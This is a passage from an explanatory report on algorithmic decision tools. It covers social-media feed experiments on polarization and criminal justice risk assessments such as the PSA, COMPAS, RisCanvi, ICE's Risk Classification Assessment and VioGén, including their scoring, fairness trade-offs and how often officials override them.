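| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Consenting users in 2020 | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on or off on X | 7 weeks | 4,965 | Some views more conservative after switching on; none detected after switching off |
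| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1 week | 1,256 | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | 9,386 | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or more extreme videos on a copy of YouTube | About 23 minutes | 8,883 | Little or none |

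The X experiment and the Meta study agree where they tested the same thing, although reports often contrast them. Both switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and both found no change in attitudes. The X experiment's new result came from switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it. Finding no change after switching an algorithm off is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm never had an effect. Nobody has run the switching-on half of the experiment on Facebook or Instagram, and it would be hard to now, because few users have spent years without a ranked feed.

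Switching on X's algorithm did not affect affective polarization, or dislike of the other party, but removing hostile posts from X did. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, political posts made up 50% of the algorithmic feed and 47% of the chronological one, so people who switched feeds still saw a similar share of political posts. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of the posts that seemed most likely to make people dislike the other party. An algorithm's effect on these feelings may depend more on how many such posts it shows than on whether it ranks posts at all.

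Platforms also differ. X attracts people who want political news, and in 2023 its algorithm favored conservative posts. In late 2020, Facebook's algorithm showed people less political content than a chronological feed would have. TikTok could differ from both because its main feed relies almost entirely on recommendations and much less on the accounts a person follows. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested that feed with automated accounts. Because these accounts have no opinions, this method can only measure what TikTok shows people, not whether it changes what they believe.

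### Effects on a whole society

These experiments miss effects that reach both groups, as does a trial that varies one bail printout at a time. Suppose ranked feeds make each person 1 degree colder toward the other party through what that person sees. Suppose they also lead politicians and journalists to post more angrily to get attention, which makes everyone another 5 degrees colder, whichever feed they use. An experiment that switched off the ranking for a few thousand people would find an effect of 1 degree, because both groups would still be exposed to the angrier politicians and journalists. Switching it off for everyone might eventually have an effect of 6 degrees.

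These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials are poorly suited to outcomes such as a society's polarization, because people on social media constantly influence one another. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, since users would share divisive material less often and prominent accounts would have less reason to post it.

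*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate such collective effects. In the model, a chronological feed consistently makes the online debate less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in individual users' polarization. Both can be true because people can mix more across political lines without liking each other any better. But a simulated debate is weaker evidence than a real one and can't establish that a platform-wide change would have the same effect.

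The collective effect could also be smaller than the individual one, or even in the opposite direction. A chronological feed rewards accounts for posting constantly, so if everyone used one, activists might post more often. Ranked feeds can't explain all of the rise in American polarization, because much of it happened before they existed. Twitter, for example, introduced its algorithmic feed only in 2016.

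An experiment that changed the feed for randomly chosen towns or large groups of friends, like one that randomizes whole courthouses, would capture much of the influence people have on one another. It would still miss the behavior of national politicians and news outlets, because they post for every town at once.

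## How do criminal justice tools turn a record into a recommendation?

A bail tool is much simpler than a feed's ranking model. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has nine inputs, and its complete points tables fit on about three pages, so a defendant could check the arithmetic by hand. Court staff have to use software, however, because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits manual scoring as a way to prevent mistakes.

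### From a record to three scores

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, paid for the tool's development. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, report that its designers searched about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions for facts that predict whether a released defendant will miss a court hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. The more strongly a fact predicts an outcome, the more points it adds to the total for that outcome. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) excludes juvenile records and anything the defendant says in an interview, so having a job or a stable home does not affect the score.

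Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for stealing a car. He is already awaiting trial in another case, has one misdemeanor conviction, missed a hearing last year, and has never been sentenced to jail or prison. Under the rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), he gets the points below. A dash means the fact doesn't count toward that outcome.

| Fact | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
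|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | – | – |
| No past sentence to jail or prison | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
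| Result | Score 4 of 6 | Score 5 of 6 | No flag |

The last row comes from a conversion table, which turns 3 or 4 points for missed hearings into a score of 4, and 7 or 8 points for new arrests into a score of 5. The violence total produces only a flag, which appears at 4 points. If the man had taken the car by force, the charge would have added 2 points to that total, enough for the flag.

Some of these points depend on definitions that could easily have been different. The manual uses a person's age at arrest, not at the time of the alleged offense. If police had found this man a few months later, after his 23rd birthday, he would have 5 points for new arrests instead of 7, and a score of 4. Two violent convictions from a single fight count as two. Each jurisdiction also has its own list of violent offenses, so the flag can depend on where the arrest happens.

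### The same scores in four places

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the scoring system is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning scores into a recommendation. The framework's grid has the missed-hearing score on one side and the new-arrest score on the other. Only 25 of the 36 score combinations can occur, so filling in a grid means making 25 choices.

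The man's recommendation therefore depends on where he is. The grid from Tuolumne County, California (2024) puts him on the third of four release levels. Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework* (2018) recommended regular in-person meetings, and the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* recommended intensive supervision. Arizona's grid, in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), put him in its harshest category. The last column of the table shows the result if he had missed two hearings in the past two years instead of one, which raises his missed-hearing score from 4 to 5 and leaves his new-arrest score at 5.

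| Place | One missed hearing | Two missed hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Tuolumne County | Release with automated monthly check-ins | The same |
| Utah | Release with weekly or monthly meetings | Release with maximum conditions, such as electronic monitoring or home detention |
| New Orleans | Release with two meetings and two phone calls a month | A detention hearing |
| Arizona | Maximum conditions if released | The same |

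These grids date from different years, and the courts may have revised them since. The man is the same in every row, but his second missed hearing makes no difference in Tuolumne County, while in New Orleans it leads to a hearing on whether to keep him in jail. Much of the influence that people attribute to the PSA belongs to whoever chose the recommendation for each box in the grid.

Even a simple grid can contain a strong value judgment. Arizona added the two scores, and the man's total of 9 was just enough for the harshest category. Adding the scores treats one step up in the risk of a missed hearing as exactly as serious as one step up in the risk of a new arrest. Under the 2022 requirements, courts must report the scores separately and not combine them.

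Frameworks also use facts that the PSA leaves out. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research gives the example of someone with no criminal history who is charged with a serious violent offense and would score very low. Arizona recommended maximum conditions for certain charges, including murder and robbery, regardless of the scores. Tuolumne County lets staff raise most defendants by one level based on the circumstances of the offense. These exceptions make the recommendation depend less on the scores.

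### What a score says about one person

Tuolumne County prints a percentage beside each score. For this man's scores, it gives a 73% chance of appearing in court and a 55% chance of avoiding a new arrest. The figures come from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, and they may not hold elsewhere. Severson and her coauthors studied 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico districts and found that 63% of people with his missed-hearing score appeared in court and 66% of those with his new-arrest score avoided a new arrest or charge. Changing the grid affects only the recommendation, not the likelihood that a score of 5 represents, which can differ from state to state.

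In New Mexico, about 40% of the 772 people with the highest new-arrest score had a new arrest or charge before their case ended. At that rate, if a judge releases 100 people with that score, about 40 will have a new arrest or charge. Detaining all 100 would mean jailing about 60 people needlessly. Moving the threshold can't separate the two groups because everyone in them has the same score, so the judge would need other information about each person.

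The 40% also may not be *this* person's risk. Suppose half of the 100 people have steady jobs, and 25% of them will be arrested again, compared with 55% of the others. The average is still 40%, but a tool that recorded employment would give each person an estimate of 25% or 55%. Both tools could be accurate about their groups. Each person belongs to many groups, and the designers choose which one the estimate describes.

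Researchers often summarize a tool's accuracy with the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Severson and colleagues found AUCs of 0.71 for missed hearings, 0.68 for new arrests and only 0.58 for the violence flag.

The flag identifies a riskier group, but it may help little in predicting what any one person will do. About 13% of people with the flag had a new violent arrest or charge, compared with about 5% of those without it, but the other 87% of flagged people had neither. People without the flag accounted for about 70% of the violent arrests and charges because there were far more of them.

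### COMPAS and its undisclosed formula

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial set of scores from Northpointe, now called equivant. ProPublica's 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, reports that the scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or staff answer from criminal records. The company told ProPublica that its formula for predicting future crime includes factors such as education and whether the defendant has a job, but it kept the specific calculations secret as proprietary.

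Critics of COMPAS and equivant, the company behind it, disagree about how many facts go into its risk score. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) write that COMPAS is based on up to 137 variables, and they worry that typing errors and missing data will produce wrong scores. In its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), equivant says that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs, such as treatment. The company has not published the formula, which would settle the question.

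COMPAS has a separate scale for pretrial release. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) lists drug abuse history, employment, and time lived in the neighborhood among the scale's inputs, none of which the PSA uses. This broader information doesn't clearly make the scores more accurate. The company says COMPAS meets the accepted standard for risk tools, an AUC of 0.70, which is about what the PSA achieved in New Mexico for missed hearings and new arrests. The comparison is rough because the tools predict different outcomes for different groups of people.

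The secrecy matters most to someone who wants to contest a score. The man in the example can see that his pending charge added 3 points to his new-arrest total, and he can object if the court dismissed that charge before his arrest. A defendant with a high COMPAS score can check the answers on the form but can't see how much each answer counted. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, took this complaint to the state's supreme court.

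### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

ProPublica's main charge against COMPAS was racial bias, based on a comparison of people's scores with what they did later. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* repeats the central finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be labeled higher risk. It adds that differences in age, gender and criminal history did not explain the racial gap in scores.

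Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, a property called calibration. Calibration matters to a judge, who sees the score and wants to know the risk. ProPublica's measure, the error rate, matters more to a defendant who will stay out of trouble and wants to know the chance of being labeled high-risk anyway.

Both sides can be right about the same scores. The table shows how a hypothetical tool labels people as high or low risk in two groups of 1,000 people each.

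| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 400 | 300 |
| People labeled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| New arrests among people labeled high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| New arrests among people labeled low risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| High-risk labels among people with no new arrest | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Low-risk labels among people with a new arrest | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

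The tool is perfectly calibrated, since people with the same label are rearrested at the same rate in both groups. Yet among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as those in group B. Among those who are rearrested, people in group B are twice as likely to get a low-risk label as people in group A.

Better programming won't remove the conflict. Let *b* be the share of a group that will have a new arrest, known as the base rate. Let *p* be the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right, and *m* the share of future arrests that the tool misses. For every 1,000 people, 1,000 × b × (1 − m) correctly get the high-risk label. Multiplying that number by (1 − p) / p gives the number who get it wrongly, and dividing by the 1,000 × (1 − b) people with no new arrest gives

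false alarm rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × (1 − m).

Suppose the share of high-risk labels that prove correct (*p*) and the share of reoffenders the tool misses (*m*) are the same in both groups, but the base rate of reoffending (*b*) is different. The false alarm rates must then differ too, unless the tool's high-risk labels are never wrong or it misses every reoffender. Outside those two cases, no tool can have both equal calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ.

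The base rates are open to question because many tools predict arrests, which depend on both what people do and whom the police stop. If police arrest members of group A more often for the same behavior, a tool can be calibrated for arrests while overstating how often group A commits crimes. The same arithmetic applies to any outcome, but the base rates may differ if a tool predicts convictions instead of arrests.

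Suppose a county wants equal error rates and raises the threshold for group A until its error rates match group B's. In group A, the tool would then give the high-risk label to 286 people instead of 500: 200 of the 400 who will have a new arrest and about 86 of the other 600. The label would now mean a 70% risk in group A and a 60% risk in group B. More than 200 people would lose the label because someone chose one definition of fairness over another, before any judge had seen their cases. Data can't show which definition is right, so an engineer who picks one is making a policy decision. If the formula is secret, the public may not know that anyone made that decision.

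### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even after a court settles on a definition of fairness, many models may satisfy it equally well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies this problem using RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It rates prisoners as low, medium or high risk based on 43 facts, 23 of which, such as education, can change during a sentence. Staff consider the rating when they advise on parole and prison conditions.

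The existing tool was bad at predicting who would return to prison for a new crime. Of 1,881 people who left prison in 2019, 29% returned within five years, and the tool missed 84% of them. Its predictions were right for 71.5% of the whole group, but predicting that nobody would return would have been right for 71%.

Singh and Castillo assembled records of about 17,500 releases and searched for better models that still used simple points. They required that signs of progress, such as more education, never raise a prisoner's score. They kept 78 models whose accuracy and fairness between groups were close to the best they had found. The points for a given fact often varied widely between models. But all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time.

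The 78 models could have disagreed much more. If *r* of them are wrong about someone, r × (78 − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is largest when the errors are spread evenly across people. If each model is wrong about 35% of people, average agreement could be as low as 54%. The real models agreed more because they tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that a prediction is right.

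For the other 30% or so, about 560 people, the prediction would depend on which of the 78 models the prison service adopted. None of them would be able to tell that an equally good model had rated them differently. Most were close to the threshold.

To resolve these cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. They compare this to the legal principle of deciding in favor of the defendant when in doubt. The policy wrongly predicted a return to prison for 28% of the people who stayed out, compared with 43% for the researchers' basic model. But it missed 31% of those who did return, compared with 17% for the basic model. For the 2019 group, this meant about 200 fewer false alarms and nearly 80 more misses. The policy is therefore an improvement only if a miss is less than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. It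 works much like raising the score needed to predict a return, and adding more models can lower the scores further but never raise them.

The 78 models are only those the search found, so another equally good model might disagree about more people. Earlier research on COMPAS data and other standard datasets often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their additional requirements may have reduced disagreement by excluding many models that were accurate but unfair or that penalized progress.

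### How widely courts and prisons use these tools

Risk tools are common throughout American criminal justice. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape* maps their use before trial, in jails and prisons, and in parole and probation. Louisiana, for example, uses a score called TIGER to help determine who can seek parole.

National counts of where bail tools are used are incomplete and several years old. Media Mobilizing Project's *Where Are PRAI Being Used* found that 11 states, and 178 counties in other states, used one of the common tools (the PSA, COMPAS, and tools developed in Virginia and Ohio). The same group's *National Tools* counted five states and 59 more counties using the PSA, but only 11 counties using COMPAS, which is much better known for the dispute over its fairness than for its use in bail. These figures rely partly on interviews from 2019.

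More recent sources suggest growth but don't give a full count. *A new scientific method for bail reform* (Negussie and Gaddy, 2023) reported that more than 50 jurisdictions used the PSA. A jurisdiction can be a small county or a whole state, so that number is a poor guide to how many defendants get a score. *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment* (Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues, 2025) describes courts as increasingly adopting such tools.

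New Mexico began using the PSA in one county in 2017 and had extended it to 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. Severson and colleagues' study used 53,268 scored cases from six of those districts. Catalan law requires a risk assessment before any prisoner is released. Prisoners in Catalonia are also supposed to have a RisCanvi assessment every six months, but most wait longer.

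## How far do judges and officers follow a risk score?

A risk tool's recommendation affects a defendant only if somebody acts on it. Officials rarely depart from some tools' recommendations but override others more than half the time. Overrides are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to find out whether the tool changed anyone's mind and whether the overrides were improvements.

### What changes when the judge sees the score

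In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the PSA's printout in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In each, the judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets a defendant leave jail without paying a deposit. The judge went against the tool's recommendation in just over 30% of cases, mostly by choosing the more lenient option. Seeing the printout raised agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

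To find out whether the printout made decisions more accurate, the researchers counted two kinds of error: setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again. Court records show only the second kind, because nobody knows what a defendant with cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Randomization gets around part of this problem. Let G be the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, and N the share who get cash bail needlessly. Together, these are all the people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. That total should be about the same with and without the printout, because chance determined which cases had one. Therefore

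N₁ − N₀ = G₀ − G₁,

where 1 means with the printout and 0 means without it. If G is 56% without the printout and 55% with it, the printout must have increased needless cash bail by one percentage point, although nobody can say which defendants were affected.

By this method, the printout made no significant difference to either kind of error. If the printout only ever moved the judge toward the recommendation, it changed 5.6% of decisions, so even if every change had been right, the error rate would have fallen by only 5.6 percentage points.

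Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool's recommendations had taken effect automatically. No cases in the trial worked that way, so they could calculate only a range, but the tool alone would have ordered more needless cash bail than the judge did. They got a similar result when they gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed.

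The results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers present them to illustrate their method, and the results could change with the full data.

### How good are judges' overrides?

Judges did worse against the algorithm in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020. Every judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation. The tool recommended detention only for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest of six possible new-arrest scores.

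The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them. They still paid attention to the tool. The share of defendants they released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

An override can mean that a judge disagrees about how risky a defendant is, or only that the judge wants to release more or fewer people overall. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. A judge who ranks defendants by risk better than the algorithm will have fewer such cases among the people released.

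Some of those low-scoring defendants were kept in jail, so no one knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this using the court's rotation of judges, which gave strict and lenient judges similar defendants. Suppose that among people below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending that trend suggests a misconduct rate of 16% if everyone below that score were released.

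Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court can't identify its better judges by their override rates. The stronger judges seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, weaker judges gave more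 weight to race, while stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the best 10%, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm. The comparison also assumes that judges should care only about missed hearings and new arrests, as the law in that city requires. Elsewhere, a judge who releases a slightly riskier defendant because the defendant has small children at home may have made no mistake.

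### Why the judge wins in one study and loses in the other

The two studies set the algorithm's threshold differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold until it released as many people as each judge did, so the algorithm was not marked down for harshness and the comparison tested only how well it ranked people by risk.

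The same judge and tool can produce both results. In the invented example below, 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released.

| | Judge | Tool at its own threshold | Tool at the judge's release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People released | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Released, then a new arrest | 18 | 10 | 16 |
| Detained needlessly | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| Total errors | 31 | 35 | 27 |

At its own threshold, the tool makes more errors than the judge because it detains so many people. This is the comparison a court needs if it plans to adopt the tool's existing recommendations. If the court can choose its own threshold, it needs the comparison at the judge's release rate, where the tool makes fewer errors.

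The first comparison also depends on the weight given to each error. In Dane County, the judge clearly did better than the PSA only if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower weights, the result was inconclusive. The PSA did not clearly do better than the judge at any weight the researchers tried.

The studies also test different things. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the algorithm's report, so that study can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. The Dane County trial does test whether a report helps judges, but only for one tool in one county. The city's algorithm may also have been better than the PSA, or its judges worse than Dane County's.

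### Overrides in parole supervision

Parole officers in Georgia also use a risk score, from 1 to 10, to decide how closely to supervise someone after prison. The recommended level is standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 or 10. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people with scores next to one of the cutoffs, all released between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them.

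Officers followed the recommendation in 6,157 of these cases, or 74%. They chose stricter supervision in 15% and more lenient supervision in 11%. People whose officers chose stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than people whose officers followed the recommendation. More lenient supervision made no significant difference.

Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers can spot people who would benefit from closer supervision. They argue that the true benefit may be even larger, because officers would tend to supervise riskier people more strictly. But their data only partly support this argument. The people supervised more strictly had more past arrests for violence, but were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for felonies, property crimes and drugs. Some of them may have been less likely to be arrested again under any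 level of supervision.

Closer supervision may reduce crime among nearly everyone who gets it, so even a real benefit wouldn't show that officers predict crime better than the algorithm does. To test the officers' judgment, researchers would have to compare the people officers picked for closer supervision with people of similar risk who got it by chance.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

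None of these studies separates the effect of a score from the effect of the recommendation that comes with it. Kentucky's 2011 law made it possible to separate them, because it added a recommendation to a score that judges already had. Albright used two research designs to measure the recommendation's effect.

The first, called differences-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. Defendants with fewer than 14 points gained a recommendation of release without money bail, and those with 14 or more did not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such releases rose from 30% to 47% in the first group and from 10% to 12% in the second. The second group's rise is used to estimate how much the first group's rate would have risen without the law. Subtracting those 2 percentage points from the first group's 17 leaves 15 as the law's effect, a 50% increase over the original 30%. Albright's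 actual estimate was also an increase of 50%.

The second design, called differences-in-discontinuities, looks only at defendants close to the cutoff. The risk label also changes there, from moderate at 13 points to high at 14, but it did so before the law too. Comparing the gap in lenient decisions between the two scores before and after the law therefore separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the label. For example, if the gap were 5 percentage points before the law and 17 after it, the recommendation would account for the additional 12. The estimated increase in lenient decisions was about 40%.

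Both estimates could be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had probably ignored before. Albright checked this at the lower cutoff, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. Judges' decisions there suggested that they had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives the range of 30 to 40% for cases near the higher cutoff.

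The most convincing evidence comes from people charged with misdemeanors who had no pending cases, convictions, missed hearings or other risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from such a person's low score, yet the share of lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points after the law.

Judges already had the risk scores, so adding a recommendation should not have changed their decisions if it only gave them information about risk. Albright proposes that the recommendation protected judges from blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone needlessly. After the law took effect, a judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release.

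Here the extra penalty for going against a recommendation, described earlier, favors leniency. If the judge faces a smaller penalty for a bad release after the law, the judge requires money bail only at a higher level of risk, and some defendants go home without paying even though the judge's estimate of their risk has not changed.

Albright's results fit this explanation but don't measure blame directly. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature or to avoid having to give a reason. An experiment could separate these motives by telling some judges that nobody will review their decisions.

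The effect may also have changed over time. Megan Stevenson studied the same law in 2018, before Albright, but measured the combined effect of everything it changed. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) concludes from earlier research that bail tools often do little to reduce the number of people in jail, and that any effect they do have shrinks, sometimes within months. Albright's data end in 2013, so the estimate of 30 to 40% covers roughly the first two years and may be too high for later ones.

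### Changing detention policy by editing a rule

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed one of the recommendations its risk tool could make. Since 2012, ICE officers have used the tool, called the Risk Classification Assessment, when deciding whether to detain people who face deportation. It rates each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports that the tool originally had four possible outputs: detention, detention with the option of paying a bond, release, or referral to a supervisor.

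ICE intended its risk assessment tool to reduce unnecessary detention, but it removed the tool's bond recommendation in 2015 and its release recommendation in June 2017. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said the second change was meant to bring the tool into line with an executive order from President Trump, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release".

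*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and just after the change on June 5, 2017. Releases fell from about 10% to about 5% of all decisions. After the change, the tool referred far fewer cases to supervisors and recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

Hausman found that officers overrode the tool only slightly more often after it became much harsher. If they had been using it as only one source of information, they should have noticed the change and overridden it much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's recommendation.

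Removing the release recommendation cut releases in half, even though officers had gone against it well over half the time. A simple count of those overrides would have understated the recommendation's power.

Hausman can't separate the effect of removing the recommendation from the effects of other edits made to the tool that day, including changes to the flight-risk scores. Officers were also already becoming stricter. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) reports that they began to depart from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, shortly after Trump took office, and describes the June edit as formalizing a policy of no release. The new policy may have made officers more willing to accept the edited tool. But a trend that began in February can't easily explain a sudden drop in June.

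An ICE spokesman told Vice that deportation officers always make the final decision (*ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*). That was true on paper before and after the June 5 edit. But the people who edited the software affected the number of releases more than any single officer could have, and they did it without a public vote or a new regulation. Such edits were not unusual, and *The Human Factor* counts 19 versions of the tool between 2012 and 2016.

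Officers continued to follow the tool under the next administration. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, according to HSToday's summary of an inspector general's report. By comparison, the judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that judges may override more often because they decide independently, while ICE officers answer to supervisors.

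### Police risk levels in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who have suffered violence from a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man, and the woman's circumstances, and the system assigns a risk level. AIthropology Lab's *Who bears the burden of proof* (2026) reports 106,972 active cases on September 30, 2026.

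Police kept VioGén's automatic risk level in 95% of assessments, according to Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The foundation's full audit, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), predates a major 2025 reform of the system, so the rate may have changed since.

The 95% includes cases in which officers would have chosen the same level themselves. These cases may be common, since officers supply the answers the system uses.

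*Datos estadísticos* (2026), a bulletin of VioGén statistics, lists four risk levels, from low to extreme, and says that each carries mandatory protection measures. These range from regular contact to continuous surveillance. The officer can therefore influence protection mainly through how they fill in the form and whether they change the level. AIthropology Lab explains that an officer can raise the level if there are signs of danger that the form doesn't capture. A level that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, and correcting it depends on the officer.

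Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, cites an analysis of 247 women who were murdered after a police assessment. The system had rated 55 of them, or 22%, as facing low or negligible risk. These cases show that an officer's power to raise the risk level is an unreliable safeguard. They don't show how accurate the system is, because any method that rates many women as low risk will miss some killings. To judge its accuracy, we would need to know how many women received each rating and how many in each group later suffered serious violence.

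The 2025 reform abolished the lowest category, "no apparent risk", and requires police to gather more information about each woman's situation. Sanz Gallardo describes the reform as an attempt to restore officers' own judgment. Counting again how often officers change the risk level would be one way to check whether it has worked.

### Overrides before the judge sees the case

Officers can often change a recommendation before it reaches a judge. Riley interviewed 74 people who work with bail tools, mostly in Virginia, where officers interview defendants in jail and prepare their scores. These officers can formally override the tool if they explain their reasons to the court in writing.

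Officers can also affect the score informally through the facts they enter. Virginia's tool counts a defendant as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week or are the main caregiver for someone. One officer told Riley they cared whether a person's time had some structure, not whether the person paid taxes on the income. Another officer might not count the same informal job, so the defendant could get a different score.

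A risk assessment tool can affect a decision even when a missed interview leaves the defendant without a score. Officers suspected that jail staff avoided the work of arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had refused them. A public defender said that prosecutors or judges could then treat the missing interview as a lack of cooperation.

These earlier choices make judges' override rates harder to interpret. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favor of detention. A judge who simply accepted such a recommendation would still count as overriding the algorithm.

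### Blame, workload and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking hard enough for evidence against it. In a related effect, anchoring, the first number or category someone sees influences how they judge everything afterward. An officer who first sees "low risk" may find an ambiguous answer less alarming than they otherwise would. Sanz Gallardo attributes police acceptance of VioGén's risk levels partly to anchoring and partly to heavy workloads and the need for standard procedures.

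An officer who fears blame may follow a risk score even while thinking it is wrong. This differs from automation bias, in which the officer trusts the score too much. Training officers to look for errors could help with automation bias, but it would do little for someone who already sees the error and is afraid to act on it.

Automation bias alone would lead people to accept harsh and lenient recommendations about equally. People who fear blame for a release that goes wrong should accept harsh recommendations more readily than lenient ones, because detaining someone is safer for them.

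| Setting | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, Dane County | Signature bond or cash bail | Just over 30% |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Detention | 54% |
| Immigration detention, before June 2017 | Release | Well over half |
| Immigration detention, 2022–2023 | Detention | 3% |
| Parole, Georgia, scores near a cutoff | Supervision level | 26% |
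| VioGén, before the 2025 reform | Risk level | 5% |

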